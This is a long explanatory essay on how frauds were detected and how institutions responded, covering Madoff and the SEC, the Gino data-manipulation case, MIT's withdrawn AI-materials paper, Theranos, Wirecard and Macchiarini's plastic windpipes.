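- In 1992 examiners wanted records held by the Depository Trust Company, which keeps track of who owns which shares, but they took them from Madoff instead of asking the company.
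- In one of two examinations in 2004 and 2005, staff drafted a request to the industry's own regulator, the National Association of Securities Dealers, for independent trade data. They never sent it, because they thought the data would take too long to review.
- In the other, an institution that Madoff had named as clearing his trades replied that his account showed no activity for the period. The official who received the reply did not follow it up.
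- After the 2005 submission, investigators asked the same industry regulator whether Madoff held any options on a particular date. The regulator reported that he held none, and they took no further steps.

Madoff was surprised that the examiners did not catch him. He told Kotz that after he gave them his Depository Trust Company account number, he expected them to call on Monday morning and the fraud to be over, Talking Points Memo reported. Two offices were examining him at the same time without knowing it, and he told one team about the other.

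Kotz found no evidence that a financial or family connection had influenced the staff, or that senior officials had interfered. He blamed inexperience, poor planning and a narrow focus on front-running. Even when staff caught Madoff in contradictions, they tended to accept his explanations. Markopolos told Congress that Meaghan Cheung, the New York official who took over the case in 2005, never understood his report and never called him. Cheung's defenders replied that she and her colleagues began investigating at once, and that Ponzi schemes are hard to identify when no investor complains.

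The examiners also discounted Markopolos because of his motives. Lamore (2005), an SEC examiner, emailed colleagues that Markopolos wanted to make money by uncovering the alleged fraud, was on a "fishing expedition", and did not understand Madoff's operations as they did. The claim about money was fair, since Markopolos had written in 2001 that he deserved compensation if there was a reward, and his employer hoped to win Madoff's clients. But his motives did not affect the number of option contracts, which he had taken from the *Wall Street Journal* and anyone could look up.

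The unsuccessful examinations also did harm, because Madoff cited them as a reason to trust him when potential investors hesitated. Many private firms saw the same warning signs and stayed away. In 2008 Markopolos emailed the SEC a second-hand story about a fund manager who had asked Madoff for his trade tickets, found that none matched the market's public record of option trades, and withdrew a large sum (the SEC later released the email as an exhibit; Markopolos (2009) had forwarded it to Kotz). That manager had done the check the SEC never did, but had no reason to publicise the result. Sceptics also could not profit by betting on a fall in the share price, as short sellers do, because Madoff's fund had no publicly traded shares.

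Madoff's fraud ended because investors were asking for more money than he could pay out, not because the critics or the SEC stopped him. He confessed in December 2008, eight and a half years after Markopolos's first submission.

### Row order and Excel's memory in Gino's data

Francesca Gino was a star professor at Harvard Business School who studied honesty and ethical behaviour. Zoé Ziani, then a doctoral student in Paris, was writing a thesis on professional networking. She doubted a 2014 paper, co-written by Gino, which reported that networking for personal advantage makes people feel dirty, because the effects seemed too large for such a slight intervention. Ziani later said that members of her thesis committee pressed her to remove her criticism of the paper. She kept looking into Gino's work with another researcher, and they took their suspicions to Data Colada, a blog run by the behavioural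 scientists Uri Simonsohn, Leif Nelson and Joe Simmons. Ethier (2026) reports in *Francesca Gino Tells Court Harvard 'Tries To Completely Sidestep' The Central Question* that the bloggers told Harvard in July 2021 that they believed Gino had manipulated data in several studies.

Some of Data Colada's evidence came from the order of rows in a spreadsheet. If a researcher sorts data by experimental group and then by participant number, the numbers should rise within each group. If group A runs 1, 4, 5, 9, 12 and group B runs 2, 3, 11, 7, 8, participant 11 is out of order, and somebody has probably moved the row or changed its number or group.

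Excel can show which, because its files contain a hidden list of the cells that hold formulas, in the order Excel calculates them. If somebody moves a row, its formula normally keeps its old place in the list. If each row in the example has a formula that adds up the participant's score, and participant 11's formula is listed between those of participants 9 and 12, the row was originally in group A.

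Data Colada examined the data behind a 2012 paper which reported that people cheat less if they sign an honesty statement at the top of a form instead of the bottom. In one experiment, eight rows were out of order, and their values strongly favoured the hypothesis. The Excel file kept a list of the order in which its formulas were calculated, which indicated that the rows it could trace had originally been in a different group. In a study from another paper, about 20 students had answered "Harvard" when asked for their year of study, and their other answers fitted the hypothesis much better than everyone else's.

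None of this shows who changed the data or why. But for one study, from a 2020 paper, outsiders could later check whether the bloggers had correctly worked out what had changed. In the study, 599 people wrote about their hopes, their duties or what they had done the day before, then read about a networking event and rated how dirty or impure it made them feel on seven items. The hypothesis was that people who wrote about duties would feel most impure. In the posted data, suspiciously few people in that group gave the lowest rating, 1, to all seven items, and too many gave all 2s or all 3s. The bloggers suspected that somebody had raised the 1s. Participants had also described their feelings in their own words, and these descriptions did not fit the suspect ratings.

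Harvard's investigators had the original file from Gino's account on Qualtrics, a survey platform, and a forensic firm compared it with the posted one. Simmons (2024), in *Harvard's Gino Report Reveals How A Dataset Was Altered*, used the result to check the blog's deductions. The firm found that impurity ratings had been changed for 104 participants. In the group that wrote about duties, 58 people's ratings were changed from all 1s to all 2s and 18 people's from all 1s to all 3s, which accounted for every all-3s participant in the posted file. Another 12 people's ratings were changed to other, higher values. The effect reported in the paper appears in the posted data but not in the original.

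Simmons was in a lawsuit with Gino when he wrote this, but the comparison uses figures from Harvard's report, and he published the data and code behind it. Gino had suggested to the investigators that honest mistakes or tampering by someone else could explain the discrepancies.

### Harvard's decision and Gino's lawsuit

The business school's investigation concluded that Gino had committed research misconduct. Its dean, Srikant Datar, placed her on leave for two years, took away her named professorship and required her to request retractions. Gino maintains that she has never "falsified or fabricated data" (Poets&Quants, 2025). In May 2025 Harvard revoked her tenure, the first known case there since the 1940s, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Harvard Revokes Tenure of Business School Professor Francesca Gino* (2025).

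In August 2023 Gino sued Harvard, Datar and the three bloggers for $25 million. Judge Myong Joun dismissed the defamation claims in September 2024, ruling that Gino was a public figure. Under US law, a public figure suing for defamation must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was true. The claim that Harvard and the bloggers had conspired to defame her therefore failed too (Poets&Quants, 2024). Gino later dropped the bloggers from the case.

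Scientific critics have fared differently under legal pressure. Legal threats closed Brookes's website of suspect biology images in 2013 without ever reaching court. In 2017 Mark Jacobson, a Stanford engineer, sued the lead author of a paper criticising his work on renewable energy, and the National Academy of Sciences, which had published it, for $10 million. He withdrew the suit the next year, and a court later ordered him to pay legal costs. The Data Colada team spent thirteen months as defendants before they won, and a critic without money or a supportive employer might well have given in. But the suit also helped their argument, because it made public Harvard's confidential 1,288-page report. Without the report, nobody outside could have checked their deductions against the original file.

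On 2 November 2026 Joun ruled for Harvard on all eight remaining claims in Gino's lawsuit, including breach of contract, sex discrimination and retaliation, cancelling a trial due in December. Chavez (2026), in *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino's Claims, Averting Trial*, reports that Joun found a substantial basis for Harvard's decision in the evidence of the time, but stressed that he was not deciding whether Gino had committed misconduct. Joun also wrote that the timing of a new misconduct policy, which the business school adopted as it began looking into her work, deserved scrutiny, but he saw no proof that the school had designed it to target her.

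In late November, Gino asked the judge to reconsider his ruling on the contract claim. Chavez and Devine Guzmán (2026) report in *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling* that her lawyers argue he deferred too much to Harvard, whose own policy demands "clear and convincing evidence" of misconduct. They also invoke the policy's six-year limit. Three of the four papers appeared in 2012, 2014 and 2015, and Harvard treated them as recent enough because Gino had cited them since. For the fourth, from 2020, Gino says Harvard relied on a timeline of computer files that its own forensic expert disputed. Her supporters include the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig and the hedge fund manager Bill Ackman, who has helped pay her legal costs.

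Harvard has countersued Gino for defamation. In October 2023 she announced on her website that she had found the correct dataset for one study and that it matched the published results. Harvard alleges that she fabricated the file, which Gino denies. *Metadata Falsificada* (Simonsohn, 2026) explains the evidence from Harvard's expert. A Mac stores the date of a spreadsheet's last save both inside the file and in the system's catalogue. Saving the file updates both dates and copying it updates only the catalogue, so the catalogue date can be later than the one inside the file but not earlier. In this file the inside date was September 2023 and the catalogue date was July 2010, so the expert concluded that somebody had backdated it by hand. According to the laptop's log, somebody plugged in a USB drive on 23 September 2023, eight days before Gino's announcement, and 18 seconds later copied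 the file over an older one with the same name.

Gino sued Simonsohn and other bloggers, and no court has ruled on the allegation. Harvard's motion for sanctions over destroyed evidence is also pending.

### An AI study with perfect results

In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a second-year doctoral student in economics, posted the paper *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* online. It reported a randomised trial in the materials laboratory of an unnamed US company, which had given an AI tool to 1,018 scientists. With the tool, they supposedly discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product prototypes. Two prominent MIT economists praised it in the *Wall Street Journal*. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate, called it "fantastic", and David Autor said "I was floored."

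A few readers doubted the paper early on. Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, questioned it when it came out, mostly because the novelty of a material is so hard to define. Stuart Buck, who runs the Good Science Project, a research reform group, read the whole paper with its appendices and publicly asked how one person could have done the work. Good Science Project's *Academic Culture and Fraud* gives some of his questions, including whether a first-year student had time to classify 3,000 sets of laboratory notes by hand in several unfamiliar fields. At ten minutes each, that alone would take 500 hours, or more than twelve working weeks. Buck later learned that others had shared their doubts privately, and some people had told him that even asking was a breach of etiquette.

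According to the *Wall Street Journal*, a computer scientist with experience in materials science approached Acemoglu and Autor in January 2025. He questioned how the AI tool worked and how a laboratory he had never heard of could have made such gains. The two economists could not resolve his doubts and took them to MIT, which began a confidential review in early February.

MIT announced the result on 16 May, declaring in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had no confidence in the source, reliability or validity of the data, or in the truth of the research. It asked the server hosting the paper to mark it as withdrawn, because Toner-Rodgers had not followed its direction to request withdrawal. He was no longer at the university. Acemoglu and Autor publicly disowned the paper. Citing student privacy, MIT did not disclose the outcome of its disciplinary review, so it has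 not said publicly whether Toner-Rodgers invented the data, altered them or received them from somebody else. It published no response from him.

The most detailed list of red flags appeared that same day on The BS Detector, a blog by Ben Shindel, who trained in materials science. *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!* begins by questioning the company described in the paper. Few firms have over a thousand people discovering materials, and fewer still divide them fairly evenly among fields as different as biomaterials and metal alloys. Shindel could think of four candidates, 3M, DuPont, Dow and Corning, and none fitted well. He also asked why a company would go to the trouble of running a huge trial, then hand the data to a first-year student instead of publishing them.

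Other objections depended on knowledge of the field. The paper measured how closely new materials resembled known ones by comparing the positions of their atoms. Shindel thought this was far too difficult for an economics student to do without help, and that a single scale for both alloys and polymers was meaningless. The paper's graph of the results also looked very much like one in a drug-discovery study it cited.

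Shindel also found the results too clean. Every outcome moved in the expected direction, and a round of dismissals just after the main analysis period supported its conclusions. This is weaker evidence than the rest, because a trial with a thousand participants and a large real effect would also give clear results. Shindel hadn't read the paper when it came out, and warning signs are easier to see once a university has disowned the work. He called the data entirely fraudulent, but said a real laboratory might have supplied figures that Toner-Rodgers then altered.

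After drafting the post, Shindel learned that Corning had filed a complaint in January 2025 about the web address corningresearch.com, which it accused Toner-Rodgers of registering. He speculated that the address had helped make the data look genuine, but he had no evidence of how anyone had used it.

### Who could demand the records

In all three cases, the critics had no authority to see the original records and needed to persuade an institution with that authority to use it.

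| | Madoff | Gino | Toner-Rodgers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First warning to someone with authority | May 2000 | July 2021 | January 2025 |
| Who could demand the records | SEC | Harvard | MIT |
| What it examined | Mostly papers and answers from Madoff | Original survey files and laptop | Not disclosed |
| Public correction | Confession, December 2008 | Leave and blog posts, June 2023 | MIT statement, May 2025 |
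| Time taken | 8½ years | About 2 years | About 4 months |

Status probably explains part of the difference in speed. Toner-Rodgers was a student, and the people who reported him were the famous economists whose praise had helped the paper. Gino was a tenured professor with lawyers, and Harvard had to follow procedures that a court might later examine. Madoff had sat on SEC advisory committees. But the SEC took longest mainly because it kept asking Madoff instead of contacting the Depository Trust Company, which it could have done at any time. Harvard, by contrast, went to the survey platform's original file. Kotz recommended that examiners always verify a sample of trades with an outside party when they face a specific allegation of fraud.

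Buck suggests checking earlier, by routinely requiring everyone who uses private company data to explain how they got it, as a mortgage applicant has to show where the down payment came from. Because everyone would be asked, the question would not imply suspicion. In the MIT case, contacting the company before praising the paper might have been enough.

Without such records, some plausibility checks can prove more than others. Markopolos's options argument was the strongest in the three cases because it compared Madoff's claim with a total that Madoff did not control. The argument from smooth returns was a little weaker, since very unlikely things occasionally happen, and someone who searches thousands of funds or papers will find some. Doubts about whether a student could do so much work, or whether a company would share its data, depend on the critic's sense of what is normal. They are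 a good reason to ask for the records, but they would also cast suspicion on an honest student who was unusually gifted or lucky.

All these checks also depend on the fraudster making mistakes. Markopolos told Congress that Madoff would have passed the five-minute test if he had claimed to own all 100 stocks in the index, instead of 30 to 35. In the 2020 networking study, whoever changed the ratings did not change the participants' own words.

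## Insiders and journalists: Theranos, Wirecard and the Karolinska Institute

Outsiders can recalculate only published figures. Theranos, a Californian blood-testing company, published almost nothing about how well its machines worked. Wirecard, a German payments company, published accounts that a large audit firm had approved. At the Karolinska Institute, a medical university in Stockholm, the surgeon Paolo Macchiarini published his results, but only people with access to his patients' records could tell that the results were wrong. In each case employees took the evidence to their superiors, who rejected it, and the public learned of it from reporters.

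### Quality control in a blood laboratory

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003, aged 19, and later ran it with Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani. The company said it could run hundreds of tests on a few drops of blood from a fingertip, and in September 2013 it began selling them in Walgreens pharmacies. Investors valued the company at about $9 billion. At the end of 2014 its own machine, the Edison, handled only about 15 of the more than 200 tests on sale. Staff ran the rest on other manufacturers' analysers, some of which they had altered to accept small, diluted samples.

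A laboratory checks its machines partly through quality control, in which technicians regularly test a sample whose contents they already know. Suppose the sample contains 50 units of a hormone and a working machine's readings scatter around 50 with a standard deviation of 2.5. If the laboratory sets its limits two standard deviations from 50, at 45 and 55, about one in 20 of a working machine's readings will fall outside them. If many more do, the laboratory should stop reporting patients' results from that machine until somebody finds the cause.

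In proficiency testing, an approved outside body sends identical samples to many laboratories without revealing what they contain, then compares their results. US rules require laboratories to test these samples the same way they test patients' blood, because a laboratory that ran them only on its best machine would learn nothing about the others.

Erika Cheung and Tyler Shultz joined Theranos in the autumn of 2013, soon after university. Cheung later told jurors she had been "star-struck" by Holmes at her interview, according to Bloomberg News' *Theranos Whistle-Blower Tells of Being 'Star-Struck' by Holmes*. Within months she had seen the Edison repeatedly fail quality control. CNN's *Former Theranos lab worker details concerns* reports that she also described what she called a manipulation of data to make the device pass. The Edison produced several readings for each sample, and staff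 could delete outliers before averaging the rest.

That practice is harmless if a fixed rule decides which readings to drop, but not if someone chooses them after seeing the result. For example, a control sample with a known value of 50 might give six readings of 41, 46, 50, 55, 70 and 74. Their average is 56, which fails the check. Without the two highest, the average is 48, which passes. A patient's blood has no known value, so nobody can tell which readings to drop, and the patient's result includes the machine's full error.

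Holmes's lawyers attacked this evidence at her trial. MassDevice's *Theranos whistleblower testifies to blood analyzer inaccuracies* reports that they stressed Cheung's junior rank and got her to agree that the quality control checks had not used patients' blood. But laboratories everywhere use prepared material for these checks, because the correct result has to be known in advance.

Shultz compared the company's claims with its own experiments. By his account, Theranos claimed that its syphilis test caught 95% of infected samples, but the machines had caught 65% in one run and 80% in another. Both employees also learned that the laboratory had run proficiency samples on the Edison and on commercial analysers and got different results, and that managers had submitted only the commercial results. In March 2014 Shultz used a false name to describe the practice to New York State's laboratory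 regulator, and an official replied that it amounted to cheating. Balwani argued that ordinary proficiency testing compares laboratories that use similar equipment, and that nobody else had an Edison. That was a real difficulty, but it didn't justify ignoring the Edison's results.

In April 2014 Tyler Shultz emailed his concerns to Holmes. Balwani sent back a scornful reply, and Shultz resigned. Cheung left the same month. She testified that she had warned colleagues, managers, a top executive and a board member, all of whom rebuffed her, according to Fox Business' *Elizabeth Holmes trial*. The board member was George Shultz, a former US secretary of state and Tyler's grandfather, who believed Holmes.

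### John Carreyrou and the company's lawyers

Some outsiders had doubts by then. In early 2015 John Ioannidis, a Stanford professor who studies the reliability of medical research, wrote in the medical journal *JAMA* that Theranos had published no peer-reviewed evidence for its technology. Eleftherios Diamandis, a clinical chemist in Toronto, questioned the company's claims a few months later. They could show that the evidence was missing but not that the tests failed.

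Adam Clapper, a Missouri pathologist and blogger, had similar doubts after reading a magazine profile of Holmes and tipped off John Carreyrou, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter. Clapper had been in touch with Richard Fuisz, an inventor whom Theranos had sued over a patent. Fuisz had a grudge, but he also knew of a potential source, Adam Rosendorff, who had just resigned as Theranos's laboratory director.

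According to Dark Daily, a news service for clinical laboratories, Carreyrou later said that he could not have broken the story without Rosendorff, Shultz and Cheung, and that corroboration from Shultz and Cheung was critical. He also interviewed doctors whose patients had received alarming results that other laboratories contradicted, and had his own blood tested at Theranos and a competitor, which gave different results. A single comparison proves little, because results also differ between ordinary laboratories, but it fitted what the insiders had told him.

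David Boies, one of the best-known trial lawyers in the United States, represented Theranos. In 2015 Tyler Shultz went to his grandfather's house to talk about the matter and found two lawyers from Boies's firm there with legal papers. They accused him of leaking trade secrets and wanted him to name other people who had talked to Carreyrou. He refused to sign, and his parents spent more than $400,000 on his defence. A stranger handed Cheung a threatening letter outside her new workplace. MassDevice reports that she expected the company to sue her for talking to Carreyrou.

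The lawyers also threatened the newspaper. Holmes appealed to Rupert Murdoch, who controlled its parent company and had put $125 million of his own money into Theranos, but he declined to intervene. Carreyrou's first article appeared in October 2015. Theranos called it factually and scientifically wrong, and blamed inexperienced and disgruntled former employees.

### The inspection, the voided tests and the trials

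In September 2015, Cheung had already written to the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that licenses clinical laboratories. Inspectors arrived at the company's laboratory in Newark, California, within days, about three weeks before the first article. CMS later described the visit in its sanctions letter as a "recertification and complaint survey", so it was both a routine check that was already due and an investigation.

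The inspectors finished in December, and CMS told Theranos in January 2016 that its practices posed "immediate jeopardy" to patients. According to the Washington Post's *CMS* (2016), the agency uses that term for violations that have caused or are likely to cause serious injury or death. One of the main concerns was a blood-clotting test that doctors use to set doses of the blood thinner warfarin. A patient whose dose is too high may bleed, and one whose dose is too low may have a stroke. Groden (2016), in *Theranos May Have Run Blood Tests Despite Problems With Quality*, reported that 81 patients in six months had received blood results without adequate quality control. In Business Insider's *'A very damning letter'*, Jerry Yeo, who directed the clinical chemistry laboratories at the University of Chicago, called such a warning "highly unusual and rare".

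The inspectors also confirmed what Cheung had seen of the Edison. In October 2014, 29% of the quality control checks on Theranos's own machines fell outside the limits. If the limits were set at two standard deviations and the readings were centred correctly, the readings varied almost twice as widely as expected. Rerunning a failed check would have hidden the problem, because a machine with that failure rate would pass at least one of three tries about 98% of the time.

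The company replied that it had already suspended the affected tests and hired new laboratory directors, according to Fortune (2016). FDAnews' *CMS Rebukes Theranos for Deficiencies at California Laboratory* reports that the company also pointed out that CMS had made no findings on proficiency-testing "cheating" or on manipulating data to make its machines look better. This was a fair point, because the inspectors had established that the machines were unreliable but not that anyone had deliberately hidden it.

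Dark Daily (2016) reports that CMS rejected the company's corrections in March and, in July, revoked the laboratory's licence and barred Holmes and Balwani from running any laboratory for two years. Meanwhile Theranos had voided every result the Edison had produced in 2014 and 2015. It eventually voided or corrected almost a million results, including tests on the other analysers.

Prosecutors charged Holmes and Balwani with fraud in June 2018, and the company closed that autumn. Holmes testified that she had believed what her scientists told her. In January 2022 a jury convicted her on four counts of defrauding investors. It acquitted her on the four counts concerning patients, who had been the main worry of the two young laboratory workers, and could not agree on three others. Another jury convicted Balwani on all twelve counts, including those about patients. Holmes was sentenced to just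 over 11 years in prison and Balwani to nearly 13.

A federal appeals court upheld both convictions in February 2025. Balwani then argued that the court had used the wrong standard when it rejected his claim that investors had given false testimony (Law360, *Balwani Takes Theranos Conviction Challenge To Justices*). The Supreme Court declined to hear his case (Law360, *Justices Won't Hear Ex-Theranos Exec's Conviction Challenge*). In January 2026, Holmes asked the Trump administration to shorten her sentence, which had almost six years left (ABC News, *Elizabeth Holmes asks Trump administration to commute her prison sentence*, 2026). According to Faheid (2026, *Elizabeth Holmes reportedly approved to move to halfway house next year*), she has approval to move to a halfway house in August 2027.

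### Wirecard's partners and the money in trust

Wirecard processed card payments for shops and websites from its headquarters near Munich. In 2018 it joined the DAX, the index of Germany's largest listed companies, and at its peak investors valued it at about €24 billion. Much of its reported growth came from Asia, where it often had no licence to process payments itself. It said it referred merchants there to "third-party partners" in Dubai, Singapore and the Philippines, which handled the payments and owed Wirecard a commission.

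Payment processors normally hold back some money as security because they have to refund shoppers if a merchant goes bankrupt before delivering the goods. Wirecard said that its commissions went into bank accounts controlled by a trustee for this purpose. If its partners had handled €10 billion in a year and owed Wirecard 2.5% of it, Wirecard would have reported €250 million of revenue, and the balance in trust would have grown by the same amount. No shopper's payment would have passed through Wirecard's computers, and none of the cash would have reached its own accounts. Somebody could therefore invent such a business by forging only the contracts, the partners' statements and the trustee's letters.

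An auditor can check a bank balance by asking the bank directly. The audit firm EY approved Wirecard's accounts for about a decade, and for several years it relied on documents from the trustee and from Wirecard instead of asking the Singapore bank that supposedly held the money. In 2023 Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it from taking on new audits of listed companies for two years. The SEC had likewise failed to verify Madoff's trades with independent third parties.

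### Pav Gill's files

Pav Gill became Wirecard's senior lawyer for Asia in Singapore in 2017. The next spring a colleague told him that a regional finance manager had taught staff how to invent revenue. Money would go from Wirecard's own bank in Germany to a subsidiary in Hong Kong, then to an outside "customer", and then back to a Wirecard company in India, where it would look like a sale. Gill got approval to hire a Singapore law firm, Rajah & Tann, which in May 2018 reported signs of forgery and false accounting.

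Headquarters then took control of the inquiry, and Jan Marsalek, the chief operating officer, became involved. The inquiry stalled, and Gill says the company forced him out that September. He kept a large archive of emails and documents. His mother, worried about his safety, contacted journalists, and the files reached Dan McCrum of the *Financial Times*.

McCrum had questioned Wirecard's accounts since 2015, working mostly from public documents, and the company had dismissed his questions. Short sellers sell borrowed shares and profit if they can buy them back at a lower price. Two of them anonymously published a report in 2016 accusing Wirecard of money laundering. The company denied it, and the authorities investigated the short sellers.

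Gill's files gave McCrum the internal emails he had lacked. From 30 January 2019 he and Stefania Palma, the newspaper's correspondent in Singapore, reported on the suspected forgeries and the law firm's findings. Singapore police raided Wirecard's offices within days, and the shares lost around 40% of their value. Wirecard called the articles false and defamatory and sued the newspaper. In March the company published a summary of the law firm's work, saying that the firm had found no material effect on Wirecard's accounts but that a few local employees might have broken the law.

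This reply was hard to refute, because Gill's documents concerned tens of millions of euros at most in a company that reported sales of €2 billion. They showed that people in the Singapore office had forged documents, but not that most of the company's profits were imaginary.

### The regulator acts against the critics

On 18 February 2019 BaFin, the German financial regulator, banned investors from placing new bets against Wirecard's shares for two months. It had never before protected a single company in this way. In April it filed a criminal complaint against McCrum, Palma and several short sellers for suspected market manipulation.

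BaFin had some reason for suspicion. In 2008 critics had attacked Wirecard's accounts, and German authorities prosecuted two men who had secretly bet against the shares beforehand. Short sellers profit from false rumours if other people believe them. Munich prosecutors had also passed on a baseless claim from Wirecard's side that Bloomberg journalists were trying to extort money from the company.

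Even so, BaFin pursued the people who had questioned Wirecard much harder than it examined the company's accounts. It left the accounts to a private enforcement panel, which reportedly gave the work to one employee. BaFin argued that it had legal authority over Wirecard's bank but not over the parent company, which it classed as a technology firm. Investors understandably took the ban as support for Wirecard, and that spring the Japanese investment group SoftBank agreed to invest €900 million.

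In July 2019 Wirecard presented a recording in which supposed short sellers appeared to know about a forthcoming article in the *Financial Times*. The newspaper held back further stories while an outside law firm examined its journalists, and resumed publishing only after the firm found no evidence of collusion. Prosecutors dropped the case against McCrum and Palma in September 2020, three months after Wirecard collapsed. BaFin's president lost his job in January 2021.

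### From the KPMG audit to the Munich trial

In October 2019 the *Financial Times* published internal spreadsheets listing customers of the Dubai partner. When its reporters contacted those customers, several said they had never heard of the partner, and others had gone out of business. The reporting now concerned the main source of Wirecard's profits. Under pressure from investors, the company's supervisory board hired the audit firm KPMG for a special examination.

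KPMG reported in April 2020 that it could not confirm that the third-party revenue for 2016 to 2018 existed, or that the trust accounts held about €1 billion. Partners had refused to cooperate and original documents were missing. Wirecard said that KPMG had found no incriminating evidence, which was literally true but very misleading.

EY now insisted on proof from the banks. The money was by then supposed to be in the Philippines, but in June two banks there said that Wirecard had never been their client and that the documents were forgeries. On 18 June Wirecard announced that €1.9 billion was missing, about a quarter of its balance sheet. Markus Braun, the chief executive, resigned the next day. Marsalek fled, and the company filed for insolvency a week after the announcement. *Milliarden-Betrug bei Wirecard* (Moechel, 2026) puts the damage at about €24 billion. That roughly matches the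 company's peak market value, so most of it is probably lost share value rather than stolen cash.

Braun and two others have been on trial in Munich since December 2022, and the verdict is due on 14 January 2027 after more than 300 hearing days, according to the news agency dpa's *Wirecard* (2026). Prosecutors say Braun and his associates invented billions of euros of sales. Oliver Bellenhaus, a co-defendant who ran the Dubai business, has confirmed the main charges as a witness for the prosecution. Braun says that the business was real and that Marsalek's group diverted its profits without his knowledge.

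In September 2026 the presiding judge, Markus Födisch, told the court that there was no sign that the third-party business had existed, or that anyone had embezzled its profits. The court has not yet reached a verdict. Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess* reports that it may also confiscate nearly €39 million from Braun if it convicts him. Braun has been in custody since July 2020 and plans to speak for a full day before judgment, according to Heute's *Vor Wirecard-Urteil* (2026). About 50,000 shareholders will probably get nothing back, Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess in München* (2026) reports.

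### Macchiarini's plastic windpipes

Paolo Macchiarini was already famous when the Karolinska Institute and its university hospital hired him in 2010. In 2008 he and his colleagues had reported giving a patient in Barcelona a donated windpipe, stripped of the donor's cells and covered with her own. In Stockholm in 2011 he implanted a plastic windpipe in another patient. His team had first soaked the tube for about two days in stem cells from the patient's bone marrow, expecting them to grow into living tissue.

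Surgeons keep a transplanted organ alive by connecting its blood vessels to the patient's, but a plastic tube has none. A healthy windpipe also has a lining of tiny hairs that sweep mucus out of the lungs. Without that lining, mucus and bacteria collect, and the tube may come loose from the tissue around it. Pierre Delaere, a windpipe surgeon in Leuven, Belgium, argued for years that these problems meant the method could not work. The institute dismissed a complaint he made in 2014.

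Macchiarini implanted plastic windpipes in eight people between 2011 and 2014, three in Stockholm, four in Russia and one in the United States. Seven have died, and surgeons removed the eighth patient's implant. Several died months or years after the operation, and some had been very ill beforehand, so an outsider who heard of a death could not be sure that the windpipe had caused it.

Four doctors at the hospital, Matthias Corbascio, Thomas Fux, Karl-Henrik Grinnemo and Oscar Simonson, had seen the patients, one of whom spent years in intensive care. In 2014 they compared six of Macchiarini's papers with the medical records and gave the institute's head, Anders Hamsten, a long report. They said that the papers described patients as healthier than the records did, included examinations that did not appear in the records, and concealed complications. They also said that Macchiarini had lacked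 ethical approval.

Hamsten appointed Bengt Gerdin, a retired professor of surgery from Uppsala University, as external investigator. In May 2015 Gerdin concluded that Macchiarini had committed misconduct in seven papers. Macchiarini denied this and submitted further documents. In August Hamsten cleared him, saying the work fell short of the institute's standards in some respects but was not misconduct. *The Lancet*, which had published the most important papers, ran an editorial welcoming the decision. The four doctors later said that hospital managers had threatened them with dismissal, and that they had been reported to the police for reading patients' records.

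### A documentary and a reversal

In January 2016 the Swedish public broadcaster SVT showed *Experimenten*, a three-part documentary by Bosse Lindquist. It included patients' accounts and medical footage that viewers could compare with Macchiarini's published claims. One of the Russian patients, Julia Tuulik, had not been close to death before her operation, which undermined the argument that the implants were a last resort. The same month *Vanity Fair* reported that Macchiarini had exaggerated his CV and deceived his fiancée, a television producer.

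Hamsten resigned in February and admitted that he had misjudged Macchiarini, and the institute dismissed the surgeon in March. Hamsten had had most of the evidence about the papers since 2014. A national expert panel found misconduct in 2017, and the institute's new head reached the same conclusion in June 2018.

The 2018 decision also went against one of the doctors who had exposed the case. The institute held seven authors responsible for misconduct, including Grinnemo, a co-author of the first paper on the plastic windpipe. It used a milder term, "blameworthy", for others, including some of his fellow complainants. Grinnemo disputed the finding. The institute reasoned that anyone who signs a paper answers for it, and that reporting the problems later does not remove that responsibility. This is defensible, but insiders often know about wrongdoing because they took part in it, and a co-author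 who reads the decision may well choose to keep quiet.

Prosecutors closed the criminal case and later reopened it. In 2022 a district court convicted Macchiarini of causing bodily harm to one patient, gave him a suspended sentence, and acquitted him over the other two. In June 2023 an appeals court found him guilty of gross assault against all three Stockholm patients and sentenced him to two and a half years in prison. He maintained that he had been trying to save their lives. Sweden's Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal.

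Journals have moved more slowly. *The Lancet* did not retract the 2008 paper on the Barcelona operation until 2023. Murray and Wilmshurst (2026), in *UCL's Research Misconduct Network*, allege that it led other surgeons to attempt operations in which patients died, and that few of the publications building on it have been withdrawn. They also accuse some of Macchiarini's collaborators in London of misconduct, though this is an allegation, not a finding. Two papers from 2009 and 2010 on the same operation have not been retracted. According to Retraction Watch's *Elsevier to 'soon investigate' two Macchiarini papers* (2026), their publisher, Elsevier, said in August 2026 that it would investigate them "soon", more than a year after two critics had asked for their retraction.

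### What the reporters added

The four Stockholm doctors had the most complete proof. Anyone with medical training could compare a paper with the patient's records and see the difference, as Gerdin did. Cheung and Shultz could prove that a machine gave unreliable results, but not what Holmes had told investors, which prosecutors had to establish from emails and the investors themselves. Gill could prove forgery in one office. His documents pointed towards the missing €1.9 billion, but only the banks could show that the money did not exist.

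The strength of the proof did not determine how quickly anyone acted on it. The Stockholm doctors had to convince the head of the institution that had hired Macchiarini and benefited from his fame, while Cheung wrote to CMS, which had no stake in Theranos and could send inspectors. CMS announced its main finding about four months after her letter. The Karolinska Institute took about a year to clear Macchiarini and another seven months to dismiss him. BaFin was independent of Wirecard, but it saw its job as protecting the market from manipulation, so it treated the articles about the company as possible manipulation.

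Corroboration mattered most in the Theranos and Wirecard cases, because each insider had seen only part of the business and had left on bad terms. Carreyrou could compare three former employees' accounts with each other and with those of doctors who had never met them. McCrum's colleagues called the Dubai partner's supposed customers, which Gill could hardly have done while he worked for Wirecard. EY could have made the same simple check years earlier.

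The newspapers' lawyers also gave the insiders some protection. Shultz's family could afford to resist Boies's firm, but many families could not, and a newspaper can publish what a source knows without making the source defend it in public. However, Theranos identified Shultz and Cheung as sources before the first article appeared, and the *Financial Times* could not stop BaFin from reporting its journalists to prosecutors.

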